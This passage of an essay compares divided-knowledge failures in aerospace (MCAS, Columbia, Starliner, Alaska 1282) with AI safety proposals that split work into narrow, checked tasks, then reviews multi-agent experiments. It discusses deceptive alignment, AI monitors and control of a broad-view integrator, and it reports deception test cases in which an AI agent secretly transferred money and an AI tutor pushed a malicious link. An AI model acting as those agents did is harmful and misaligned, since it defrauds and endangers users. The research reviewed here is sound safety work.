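For the second row, the fourth step leads to a believable false reading with nothing to compare it to. The analyst then has to ask why the pilots might not stop MCAS. The same reading would shake the control column and corrupt the instruments, and the manual did not mention MCAS. The analyst would therefore investigate whether pilots would react within four seconds, which Boeing had assumed. In 2015, however, an analyst would have had to find this row among thousands of others, which is harder than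 choosing it after two crashes.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found the same causes as older methods plus others, often involving software or people. In one test on a nuclear plant design, only the STPA team found the cause of a real accident that nobody had told the analysts about. Many of these comparisons come from people who developed or teach STPA. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a collision-avoidance system for cars and found a smaller difference. STPA found more software errors and slightly more harmful interactions, while FMEA found more component failures.

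STPA also gives no probabilities, which airliner certification needs, and it has no test for whether the list is complete. Its greatest weakness when knowledge is divided is the second step, drawing the diagram, because somebody has to know the connections well enough to include them. A diagram of Mars Polar Lander that left out the stored touchdown signal could have missed the fault that probably destroyed the lander. Drawing the diagram may still help, since it gives specialists a reason to meet and correct each other's understanding of the system.

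### Safety without an overview

On an aircraft carrier, crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck, often at night, and no one fully understands the whole operation. Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts explained how crews manage this in *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993). Their study is part of the research on high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work but have few serious accidents.

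Weick and Roberts found the explanation in how people connected their actions, which they called heedful interrelating. Each person pictures how their job fits with what others are doing and adjusts it to the needs of the whole. When an aircraft approaches, for example, someone must set the arresting gear for its weight. A person who has the landing in mind is more likely to notice a sign that the wrong type of aircraft is coming than one who treats the weight as a number to enter, even if both enter it correctly. Weick and Roberts argued that accidents become more likely when people attend only to their own tasks, even if each person remains skilled.

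An earlier carrier study, by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Roberts in 1987, described constant talk over several channels, with people listening for anything that sounded wrong. Even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without first having to persuade a launch manager.

The Columbia board summarized high-reliability theory as the view that reliable components make a reliable system. The carrier study does not fit that summary well, since its main point is that reliability depends on how people's work connects. The study also weakens the idea that safety requires one person who understands everything, because a group can do without such a person if its members pay attention to how their jobs connect.

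Carrier crews have advantages that aircraft designers lack. They repeat the same operation many times a day, can often see the result within seconds, and work on the same deck. The people who designed MCAS and the people who approved the pilots' manual worked on different schedules, and the combined effect of their decisions appeared in flight only years later. The researchers also chose organizations with good records, which biases the sample in the opposite direction from studying only disasters. Leveson and colleagues objected in 2009 that the studies had observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could put safety first with little harm to the mission.

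### Can more checks make things worse?

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view against the history of U.S. nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many near misses, some of them involving safety measures. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near the early-warning radar base at Thule, Greenland. The plane was part of a standing patrol that watched the base so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a communications failure. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

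Sagan later described three ways in which extra safeguards can backfire. They can add a path to failure that was not there before, as at Thule. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch a mistake, or they may feel safe enough to take larger risks. The middle problem is easy to illustrate with invented numbers:

| Reviewers | Chance that nobody catches a given flaw |
|---|---|
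| One careful reviewer, who misses 10 percent of flaws | 10% |
| Two careful reviewers whose mistakes are independent | 1% (0.1²) |
| Two careful reviewers, when 30 percent of each one's misses have a shared cause | 3.5% (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.07²) |
| Two reviewers who rely on each other, so that each misses 35 percent | 12% (0.35²) |

The third row resembles NASA's launch reviews, in which several levels relied on the same analysis. In the last row, adding a reviewer makes the check worse. The figures do not show how often this happens, but they do show why the number of signatures on a form is a poor measure of safety.

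The Columbia board wrote that extra layers of protection are not always the best choice, because they add complexity and can interact in unintended ways. It still recommended a new authority. A safeguard can introduce a danger and still prevent more accidents than it causes, but someone has to analyze it as part of the system. Boeing did not do that in 2015, when it accepted a software change that disabled the sensor alert on most MAX aircraft.

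### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, about six minutes after Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of the side of the plane, a nearly new 737 MAX 9. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an optional emergency exit. The four bolts that should have held it in place were missing. Eight people had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets beside it, but nobody created the required record of its removal. Without that record, nothing in Boeing's system required anyone to reinstall or inspect the bolts. Elizabeth Lund, a Boeing executive, told an NTSB hearing that another crew then closed the plug so the aircraft could be moved outdoors. Replacing the bolts was not that crew's job, and it relied on the paperwork to show any unfinished work. The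 aircraft made about 150 flights before the plug came off.

This was a very simple case of divided knowledge, since the workers who opened the plug knew that the bolts were out and the crew that closed it apparently did not. But in its 2025 report, the NTSB mainly blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its workers so that they could follow the removal process consistently. It also faulted the FAA's oversight. Problems with the removal process had gone on for years. The reforms after the MAX crashes had focused on how Boeing designs aircraft and gets them approved, while this accident began on the factory floor. The accident is therefore weak evidence about whether those reforms improved design, but it shows that Boeing's new safety organization had not fixed a basic handover between two crews.

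### Starliner and the return of an old argument

Boeing's Starliner capsule was a test of the remedies at both Boeing and NASA. NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station in vehicles the companies would own, and it supervised them less closely than it had supervised the shuttle contractors.

On Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, the capsule took the wrong time from its rocket's clock, fired its thrusters at the wrong moment and used so much fuel that it could not reach the station. A joint NASA and Boeing team investigated two coding errors and a loss of communication. Boeing had tested the software for different stages of the mission separately instead of testing the whole system together. John Mulholland, who managed the program at Boeing, acknowledged that a longer integrated test with the rocket would have revealed the clock error.

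On the crewed test flight, launched on 5 June 2024, five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station. The capsule could not move forward until the crew and controllers recovered four of them. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the findings that NASA released on 19 February 2026. Tests before 2019 had shown that heat might push the thrusters past their qualified limits. Thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed flights, but NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem.

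The investigators interviewed 66 people and named three root causes, none of them a broken part:

- NASA's hands-off approach had left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft to accept it as a service.
- Boeing had not integrated the design well enough to keep the thrusters within their limits.
- The program's wish to have two successful providers had led it to accept more risk.

Divided knowledge explains the first two better than the third. Aerospace America reports that NASA's "limited touch" management left the agency without the understanding it needed to certify the vehicle. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* adds that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing and had not used its contractual right to see Boeing's flight simulator data. NASA could therefore have obtained some of the missing knowledge by asking for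 it.

The debate over how to bring the astronauts home resembled the one Thiokol's engineers had before the Challenger launch. Some of those interviewed felt that they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others recalled yelling in meetings and said that overly optimistic colleagues discouraged dissent. This time NASA chose the cautious option. It brought Starliner back empty in September 2024 and returned the astronauts on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Starliner landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down, leaving no backup for one direction of control. If the last thruster for that direction had failed too, a crew on board would have died.

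NASA was much slower to classify the flight as a serious mishap. According to NASA's Office of Inspector General, this took 21 months, partly because the reporting rules were ambiguous. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, thought that classifying it soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide about the return. NASA gave it the most serious grade, Type A, in February 2026.

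NASA reported on 28 September 2026 that the investigation had produced 61 recommendations. Boeing has changed the heat protection around the thrusters and plans to redesign a valve. The next Starliner flight, possibly in December 2026 or January 2027, will carry no crew, and NASA hopes to put astronauts aboard again by 2028. NASA also intends to order two more crewed flights because it still wants a second company that can carry astronauts, a goal that it says influenced engineering decisions on the 2024 flight.

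## Would AI work divided into small, checked tasks fail in the same way?

Most of the reforms at NASA and Boeing were meant to bring together facts that people had kept apart. Some AI safety researchers have proposed roughly the opposite for powerful AI: giving each system a small task and little information about the rest of the job, partly to limit its ability to plan. If divided knowledge helped destroy two shuttles and two airliners, dividing AI work this way could lead to the same kind of accident. The risk depends on what else the proposals include and on how closely AI systems resemble engineers.

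### Proposals for dividing AI work

Much writing about advanced AI imagines a single, very capable system that pursues goals in the world. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. Developers would build many AI systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating text or planning a route, and combine them for larger jobs. Together, the services could do whatever a single general system could, including developing new services.

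Drexler's example is engineering design. One component talks to the customer and produces an informal description of what they want, and a second turns it into formal specifications. Others propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specifications, and people guide the process. Drexler expected real systems to divide the work even further, since designing a computer chip takes different methods from designing an aircraft's structure.

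Paul Christiano's version began as a way to train AI on problems too complicated for people to judge directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds the feedback a system learns from by combining solutions to easier subproblems. OpenAI tried it on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The feedback came only from small steps, such as joining two paths to make a longer one.

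The research organization Ought studied the same idea under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand out 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each. If each copy can also hand out 100 tasks, the next level adds 10,000 more copies. Together they put in about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, although nobody works more than 15 minutes and most of them never see the original question. Ought wanted to know which hard problems such "small and mostly context-free contributions" could solve.

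Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues for supervising the process an AI system follows instead of rewarding it for results. Results can take decades to arrive, as with long-term forecasts, and a capable system may learn to produce results that only look good. Ought says engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Similarly, someone researching iron supplements could have AI systems find studies, check each one for bias and relevance, and combine those that pass. Ought calls this approach "safety by construction". It depends on breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, which Ought describes as the fundamental problem.

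Drexler and Ought both go beyond local checks. Drexler's plan includes tests of whole systems, independent reviews and teams that try to break a design. In Ought's example, programmers who trust their code reason about how its functions fit together as well as what each one does. The disasters are mainly evidence against a less thorough approach, in which a company divides the work, checks the pieces and assumes that they will work together.

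### Why a narrow view might make AI safer

Drexler argued that people can control an AI system without understanding how it works inside, by controlling what goes into it. "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have," he wrote. A system can infer some information it was not given, but only within limits. Planning also takes computing time, so developers who optimize a system for one task will tend to remove planning for anything else. An AI system that checks one function in a program, with no information about who will run the program and no memory of its earlier jobs, has little on which to base a harmful long-term plan.

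Part of this argument has weakened since 2019. Drexler expected a translation system to be unable to guide a vehicle, but developers now often give narrow tasks to general-purpose language models, which know a good deal about both translation and driving. These models are limited only by what they receive for the task and what they can do with their answers. Drexler partly allowed for this, because he thought a system could have broad knowledge of the world and still do a safely narrow task.

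Giving each worker a narrow view also fails as a safeguard if the workers can fill in each other's gaps. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes a similar point about the inside of a single model. It considers deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. Examining neurons one at a time would not rule this out, because deception lies in how neurons interact and no single neuron can be deceptive. It concludes that the pieces must be harmless individually and also unable to coordinate toward a bad result.

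He worries about pieces that work together against their overseers, whereas nobody at NASA or Boeing planned the disasters. This difference exposes a conflict in the case for narrow tasks, because a worker with too little context to plan harm may also have too little to notice that its output will cause an accident somewhere else. Aircraft carrier crews manage without an overview because each person pictures how their job fits with the others. In factored cognition, workers are expected to do without that picture.

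### The argument from the disasters

The objection can take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some serious dangers lie between parts that each meet their own requirements.
2. In decomposed AI work, each worker or reviewer sees one part and the requirements for it.
3. Someone who sees one part can recognize a danger between parts only if the requirements mention the link.
4. Therefore, when every part passes its local check, this is strong evidence about the parts but weak evidence about the whole.

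Suppose one AI system writes a tool that restores lost files with their original dates, and another writes a tool that deletes files more than 90 days old. Both tools pass every test. When a company runs them together, the second deletes the old files that the first has just restored. Ought's literature review could fail in a similar way if two papers passed every check but reported on the same patients, because the summary would count those patients twice. A reviewer who saw only one of the papers could not notice the overlap.

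Mars Polar Lander fits all three premises closely, because testers checked its software against a specification that left out the altitude rule. The removal of MCAS from the pilots' manual fits the second and third, because the official who agreed to it was working from an outdated description. Challenger supports the argument much less, because engineers saw the danger and managers overruled them. The cases show that such failures happen in engineering, but they are weak evidence of how often AI work divided into small tasks would fail in the same way.

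Several recent papers make parts of this argument:

- *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies Vaughan's ideas of structural secrecy and the normalization of deviance to AI development.
- *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares businesses with systems of AI agents, which are AI programs that use tools and take actions.
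- *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to the first premise. It points out that complex systems often fail when "independently safe features conflict", and that the risks of AI agents come less from single uses of a tool than from how tools and data combine.
- *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that current methods govern how one model responds to one input, and so cannot guarantee control over a network of models that each comply.

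Drexler similarly warned in 2019 that coupled AI services might develop risky behavior that nobody intended. Applying the lessons of the shuttle and airliner accidents to AI work divided into small, checked tasks is an inference, and its strength depends on how closely the two kinds of work resemble each other.

*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* raises a similar objection to Christiano's plan. It says that his replies settle some questions in isolation but seem to make other difficulties worse, and it finds no concrete setup in which all the parts of the plan work together.

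### Fifty subtasks and 1,225 pairs

Dangers between parts could matter more as work is divided more finely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a job has 50 subtasks, each with a 0.1 percent chance of an undetected fault after checking. If the faults are independent, the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 percent.

But 50 subtasks form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs. If each pair independently has a 0.1 percent chance of a dangerous interaction, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹²²⁵, or about 71 percent. Doubling the number of subtasks to 100 would raise the chance of a faulty part from about 5 to 10 percent. It would also roughly quadruple the number of pairs to 4,950, raising the chance of a dangerous interaction to 99 percent.

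Local checks greatly improve the odds in this example. Suppose each subtask had a 5 percent chance of a fault before anyone checked it. All 50 would be sound about 8 percent of the time, and the whole job would be free of both faults and dangerous interactions only about 2 percent of the time. Checking raises the whole job's chance of success to about 28 percent. Even perfect local checks could not raise it above 29 percent, because they do nothing about the interactions.

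The 71 percent figure depends heavily on the pairs being independent. Dangerous interactions may instead share a cause, such as an unclear specification that several workers misunderstand. If nine jobs in ten have a clean design, with a 0.01 percent chance of danger per pair, and the tenth has a muddled design, with a 0.91 percent chance, the average is still 0.1 percent per pair. But a clean job has about a 12 percent chance of containing a dangerous interaction, while a muddled one almost certainly contains several. Across all jobs, the chance of at least one dangerous interaction falls to about 20 percent.

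If we assume nothing about how the pairs are related, an average of 0.1 percent per pair is compatible with any overall chance from 0.1 to 100 percent. We therefore can't use the calculation to predict how often AI work divided into small tasks would fail. It still suggests that finding the muddled designs would be more useful than checking every part again.

Good interfaces help by reducing the number of pairs that can affect each other. The next table again uses independent pairs and the original 0.1 percent.

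| Which subtasks can affect each other | Pairs | Chance of at least one dangerous interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Any two | 1,225 | 71% |
| A fifth of all pairs | 245 | 22% |
| Any two in the same group of ten, with a hundredth of the risk between groups | 225 strong, 1,000 weak | 21% |
| Any two in the same group of ten, with no links between groups | 225 | 20% |
| Each subtask and the next one in a chain | 49 | 5% |

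The second row roughly matches the density of known interfaces in the Pratt & Whitney engine. The third row is a version of Simon's near-decomposability. In the last row, dangerous interactions are no more likely than faulty parts, so dividing the work adds fairly little risk.

These gains are real only if the links missing from the diagram don't exist. If one does exist, the risk remains and nobody looks for it, as happened with the lander's leg sensors and its stored touchdown signal. The table also leaves out dangers that arise only when three subtasks interact. Fifty subtasks form 19,600 sets of three, which is far too many to review one by one, so reviewers would need some way to rule most of them out.

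### How AI workers differ from engineers

Some facts went missing in the disasters because nobody sent them. For example, Thiokol apparently never received the Marshall engineer's memos about its joint. AI workers could all receive every document and every notice of a change within seconds, but giving everything to everyone would remove the narrow view that was supposed to limit them. Workers could also have a document without seeing why it matters. The video of Columbia's foam strike went to hundreds of people, and NASA still never found out how badly the wing was damaged.

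The ease of repeating work is probably a larger advantage. JPL never repeated its test of the lander's legs after technicians corrected the wiring, and Boeing retested its sensor alert only for the fault it had just fixed. With AI workers, a company could redo every subtask that a change might affect, or give the same subtask to several workers separately and compare the answers. This helps most in software, where tests also take little effort to run. But in 1986, engineers lacked measurements of how a cold O-ring behaved in a real joint as it opened, and more analysis could not have replaced them.

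AI workers also have no careers to protect. Worries about managers kept Rodney Rocha from sending his angriest e-mail about Columbia and made some of Boeing's certification staff afraid to report pressure. Training might have a similar effect on an AI worker. If developers reward a system for passing evaluations, it may learn to pass them in ways they did not want, which is Ought's main objection to supervising results. The people who use the work still have deadlines and customers, and after a thousand harmless runs they could grow used to a warning, much as NASA's managers grew used to foam.

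However, copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Drexler considered diversity among AI systems essential for independent checks. In the earlier example, careful reviewers each miss 10 percent of flaws, and 30 percent of those misses have a shared cause. Even ten such reviewers would let about 3 percent of flaws through, compared with one in ten billion if their mistakes were independent. Using models from different developers should help, though probably by less than the number of models suggests if they learned from much of the same text.

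Details can get lost in AI work too. If a job is too large for one system to read in full, someone or something has to summarize the pieces. A worker who does not know the overall purpose will struggle to decide what to include. The lander's mechanical engineers had this problem because nobody had explained how the software would use their sensor's signal. An AI worker with only its own instructions would be even less likely to guess how its work will be used.

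The boundaries between AI workers may also break down when developers try to improve performance. Ought warned that developers can almost always improve a system on a given measure by training all its components together, and that the components then stop making sense on their own. Its example is MuZero, a program that plays chess and Go. Training adjusts MuZero's three networks together to produce good play, so the network that appears to model how the game changes after each move need not describe the game in a way a person could check. A reviewer would learn very little from checking such a part on its own, even if the system's diagram still showed it as a separate component.

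### An AI integrator that reads everything

The most direct remedy for divided knowledge would be an integrator, an AI system that reads all the parts and is responsible for the result. Michael Teal was responsible for the whole 737 MAX at Boeing but did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor. An AI integrator could read all 50 results with their test records and compare each of the 1,225 pairs. At Boeing, it might have compared the new version of MCAS with the request to remove MCAS from the manual on the day both appeared.

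However, an integrator that sees the whole job lacks the limit that made the workers safe. It could plan across all the subtasks, and a worker that saw only one of them might be unable to tell that it was contributing to something harmful. Someone also has to plan the division, which requires a wide view too. Ought suggested that AI systems could do this, since dividing a task is itself a task, but then at least one AI system would need a broad view.

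Drexler offered several ways to control a system with a broad view. The system could suggest options without carrying them out, and people could choose among them with the help of criticism from competing systems. Monitors could also watch which services the system used. If a system that organized food production requested help making neurotoxins, the request would stand out even to someone who could not follow the system's reasoning. Such a monitor has to see requests from across the job but does not need the power to act on them.

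The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted people with technical knowledge to have more authority. With AI, the opposite may be safer, giving the system that knows the most very little power to act. But Columbia also shows the danger of separating knowledge from authority, because its engineers understood the uncertainty and could not order a photograph. An AI system in that position would need a reliable way to get its warnings to someone who can stop the work, and that person would need enough time and knowledge to judge them.

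### When can a task be divided safely?

The cases and the calculation suggest several conditions that would reduce the risk without removing it. These conditions are inferences and have not been tested.

- **The planners know the links between subtasks, and software blocks the others.** *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* favors fixed rules over AI monitors where even a small risk is unacceptable, as with medical records. A monitor makes an unsafe flow of data less likely, while a fixed rule can make it impossible.
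- **Each requirement comes with its reason.** The altitude rule might have survived in the lander's software specification if its wording had mentioned false signals.
- **A change reopens every check that relied on the old version.** This would include checks by people working on something apparently unrelated, such as a manual.
- **Someone tests the assembled result before it can do lasting harm.** The test has to include the people who will use the result, and the failures they are likely to face all at once.
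- **Reviewers have different sources of evidence.** Ten approvals based on the same summary are worth little more than one.
- **Someone outside the work can stop it.** They should not have to prove that it is dangerous before they can ask for another test.

Screening thousands of studies comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Most of the judgments are separate, a final step can look for patients counted more than once, and people can correct a bad summary before anyone acts on it. Routine changes to well-tested software may qualify too.

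A new design is much harder to divide safely, because nobody can yet list the links between its parts. A modest redesign can be worse if the old list of links still looks right, as happened when Kasper Instruments examined Canon's machine. In both cases, someone has to study the whole design before dividing it, and study it again when the parts turn out to affect each other in ways nobody planned for.

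## What have experiments with divided AI work found?

Researchers have rarely tested the argument from the disasters directly. Most experiments with divided AI work measure how often the final answer is right, and few contain a danger that the workers could miss. A 2026 study comes closer, because some of its questions were about whether an AI system was deceiving the person it worked for.

### A hidden money transfer becomes 14 routine questions

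Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, wanted to know whether people and AI could do better together than either could alone. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sources. The AI was always GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI. They tried dividing the work only on 191 questions where the model was among its least confident, and used 122 of those for the final comparison. Each question went through four steps:

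1. GPT-5-mini divided the question into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answered each subtask and rated its own confidence from 0 to 1.
3. A person had to answer any subtask rated below 0.8, and could also correct the others.
4. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one.

About a fifth of the subtasks went to people. The 59 participants were paid online workers who had experience checking AI answers but were not experts in the subjects. The table shows how many final answers were right, using the majority answer when several people worked on the same question.

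| Source of the questions | Questions | People alone | GPT-5-mini alone | Divided work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
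| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Dividing the work raised accuracy by 10, 25 and 18 percentage points in the first three rows, compared with people working alone. The FACTS Search questions suited this approach well because many chained together several facts that a person could look up one at a time. On QuALITY, people received almost no subtasks, and the divided work only matched GPT-5-mini working alone. The three gains total eight more correct answers out of 47, so chance could explain a good part of them.

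The losses on deception are much larger. GPT-5-mini judged 14 of the 17 conversations correctly when it considered each one whole, and none when it divided them into subtasks. In one conversation, an AI agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorized account. GPT-5-mini divided this conversation into 14 questions about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and none was about whether the agent was acting suspiciously. It answered every question with high confidence and sent none to a person. In another conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini divided it into ten questions about gardening.

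Sending uncertain subtasks to people could not fix this, because each small question was easy. A model can give a high-confidence answer about every column in a spreadsheet and still miss a theft. Mars Polar Lander's software specification had a similar gap, because it left out the altitude rule.

In their main text, Xu and colleagues write that dividing the work "presumably" failed because the subtasks followed the topic of each conversation and left out whether the AI was being deceptive. Their reading of the subtasks supports this explanation, but they did not test their proposed remedy, telling the model to write questions about the assistant's behavior. They used one model and one way of dividing questions, and warn against reading much into such small groups.

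A score of exactly zero suggests an even simpler fault, that the final answers may often have failed to address the question at all. About a third of the conversations in the three full collections contained no successful deception, so a system that always answered "not suspicious" should have got some right. If the 17 conversations had the same mix, the chance that all of them were deceptive would be about 0.1 percent (0.66¹⁷). They were not a random sample, so the mix may have differed. If the answers did often miss the question, the experiment shows that a job's purpose can be lost completely when the job is divided, which is probably easier to notice than the loss of one subtle clue.

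The failures on the science questions were different. On some questions, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with high confidence, but the final answer was wrong. The errors were in the intermediate answers, and the last step could not catch them.

### How teams of AI agents go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues classified the failures of teams of AI agents that exchange messages. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier version of the study, in which experts read the records of five such systems working on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the collection later grew to more than 1,600 records from seven systems.

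The 14 types fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares, apparently from a version of the study with just over 200 records:

- Poor specification or design accounts for 42 percent. An agent may ignore its instructions or its assigned role.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for 37 percent. For example, an agent may ignore what another has told it, or fail to ask when something is unclear.
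- Weak checking of the result accounts for the remaining 21 percent.

Clearer roles and better coordination helped too little to solve the problem. Cemri and colleagues expected that better models would not be enough either, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed." Vaughan wrote something similar about NASA, but this is a prediction. A count of failures also has the same weakness as a study of disasters, because it cannot show how often the same problems occurred in successful runs, or whether one agent working alone would have failed too. The newer *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise draws its list of failures only from discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

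### The same job for one agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, avoided that weakness by giving single agents and teams the same tasks, instructions, tools and total budget for reasoning. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all.

Some teams had a coordinator that handed out work and checked the results. In others, the agents could not communicate, and the system joined their answers. Two other designs let agents talk to each other directly. The table gives average success rates for the single agents and for the two simplest kinds of team.

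| Tasks | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Dividing work produced its best result in financial analysis. One agent could study regulation and news, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, without waiting for one another, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent with the same budget had to study these subjects one after another and covered each in less depth.

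In the Minecraft tasks, by contrast, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object in three turns. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although either could have seen both, and used much of its budget on messages. The agents had the facts they needed but lacked time to think, so the team's poorer performance is not evidence about missing knowledge.

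Dividing the work made almost no difference on average across all the tasks and all four team designs (a change of −0.3 percent). Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. For the software and command-line tasks, each combination was tested on only 20 examples, so small differences in those two rows mean little.

Kim and colleagues report that teams without communication amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

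A coordinator did help with one problem that resembles divided knowledge, in which an agent failed to use a fact that it or another agent had already established. The rate of this error was 16 to 25 percent for single agents, 24 percent for teams without communication, and 8 percent for teams with a coordinator. This is some support for having an AI integrator, though none of the study's tasks were designed to hide a dangerous interaction.

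Adding more agents requires more coordination, even when the division works. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents. (A token is a piece of text roughly the size of a short word.) In larger teams, coordination took up a growing share of the work. Token use doesn't measure how many interactions a team of eight would miss.

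### Two programmers who cannot see each other's code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment that most closely resembles engineers working on neighbouring parts. It has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two AI agents each wrote a different feature. Both started from the same code, but neither could see the other's instructions or changes. They could message each other at any time. When both had finished, the researchers merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

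The features were compatible, because programmers had already written code in which all the features for each library version worked together. But they overlapped, so an agent that ignored its partner could easily break something. For instance, one agent might change how a program handles images while its partner added backups to the same process.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each succeeded on only about 25 percent of the tasks. A single agent that wrote both features succeeded about twice as often. The total workload was the same in both cases, so the difficulty of the programming cannot explain the difference.

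In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each extra agent brought another feature, some decline was unavoidable because more features had to work. If each feature also had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent rate would imply about 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four, so the measured decline was steeper.

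Messages between agents reduced the number of places where both had changed the same lines, but made no significant difference to whether the combined program worked. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Pairs in which an agent began by sending a plan had conflicting edits 29 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the other pairs. One pair agreed carefully on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code would use, and their changes failed the tests even though the edits didn't conflict.

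Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it had not. In one example, an agent learned exactly where its partner would add a piece of code, then wrote its own part as though that code would not exist. In another 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised. The remaining 26 percent involved poor communication, such as an unanswered question. Most of these failures therefore happened even though the relevant message had been sent, just as Columbia's managers had heard of the foam strike and Challenger's managers had heard the engineers' warning.

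The 25 percent success rate does not measure how often parts that work separately interact badly, because a pair could also fail when one agent's own feature did not work. The researchers chose features that overlapped, so most ordinary pairs of programming tasks should be easier to combine. They also kept the agents from seeing each other's code, which a company would not have to do.

### Do groups of models bring out what only one of them knows?

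A more direct test of divided knowledge uses the hidden-profile design from the experiments with human groups. Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado adapted it for AI in *HiddenBench* (2025). They wrote or collected 65 problems, gave each model in a group some of the facts, and let the group discuss before choosing an answer. The facts given to every model pointed to a wrong answer, while the complete set pointed to the right one.

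Across 15 models, groups were right about 30 percent of the time when the facts were divided among their members. Single models given all the facts were right about 81 percent of the time, so most of the problems were within their ability. Groups tended to settle on an answer based on the evidence they shared before checking what other facts members had been given. Some models did considerably better than others, but larger models and models trained to reason at length were not reliably better.

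The result suggests that dividing facts among models can lead to wrong decisions. But the comparison was between groups and single models, so some of the difference may come from working in a group rather than from dividing the facts. As in the experiments with people, the complete set of facts also gave a clear answer, which real engineering evidence often does not.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two forecasting cases in which divided AI work failed. In one, agents that criticized each other's predictions dropped a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in a chain, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they do not show how often such failures happen.

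*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each keep private information. Some of the failures it lists can arise only because of that separation, for example when no agent discovers that another has an ability the job needs. Others also occur when agents share a workspace, such as when an agent hands out subtasks and never combines the results. Giving all the agents access to the same files would help with the first kind but would not be enough for the second.

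### A million steps without an error

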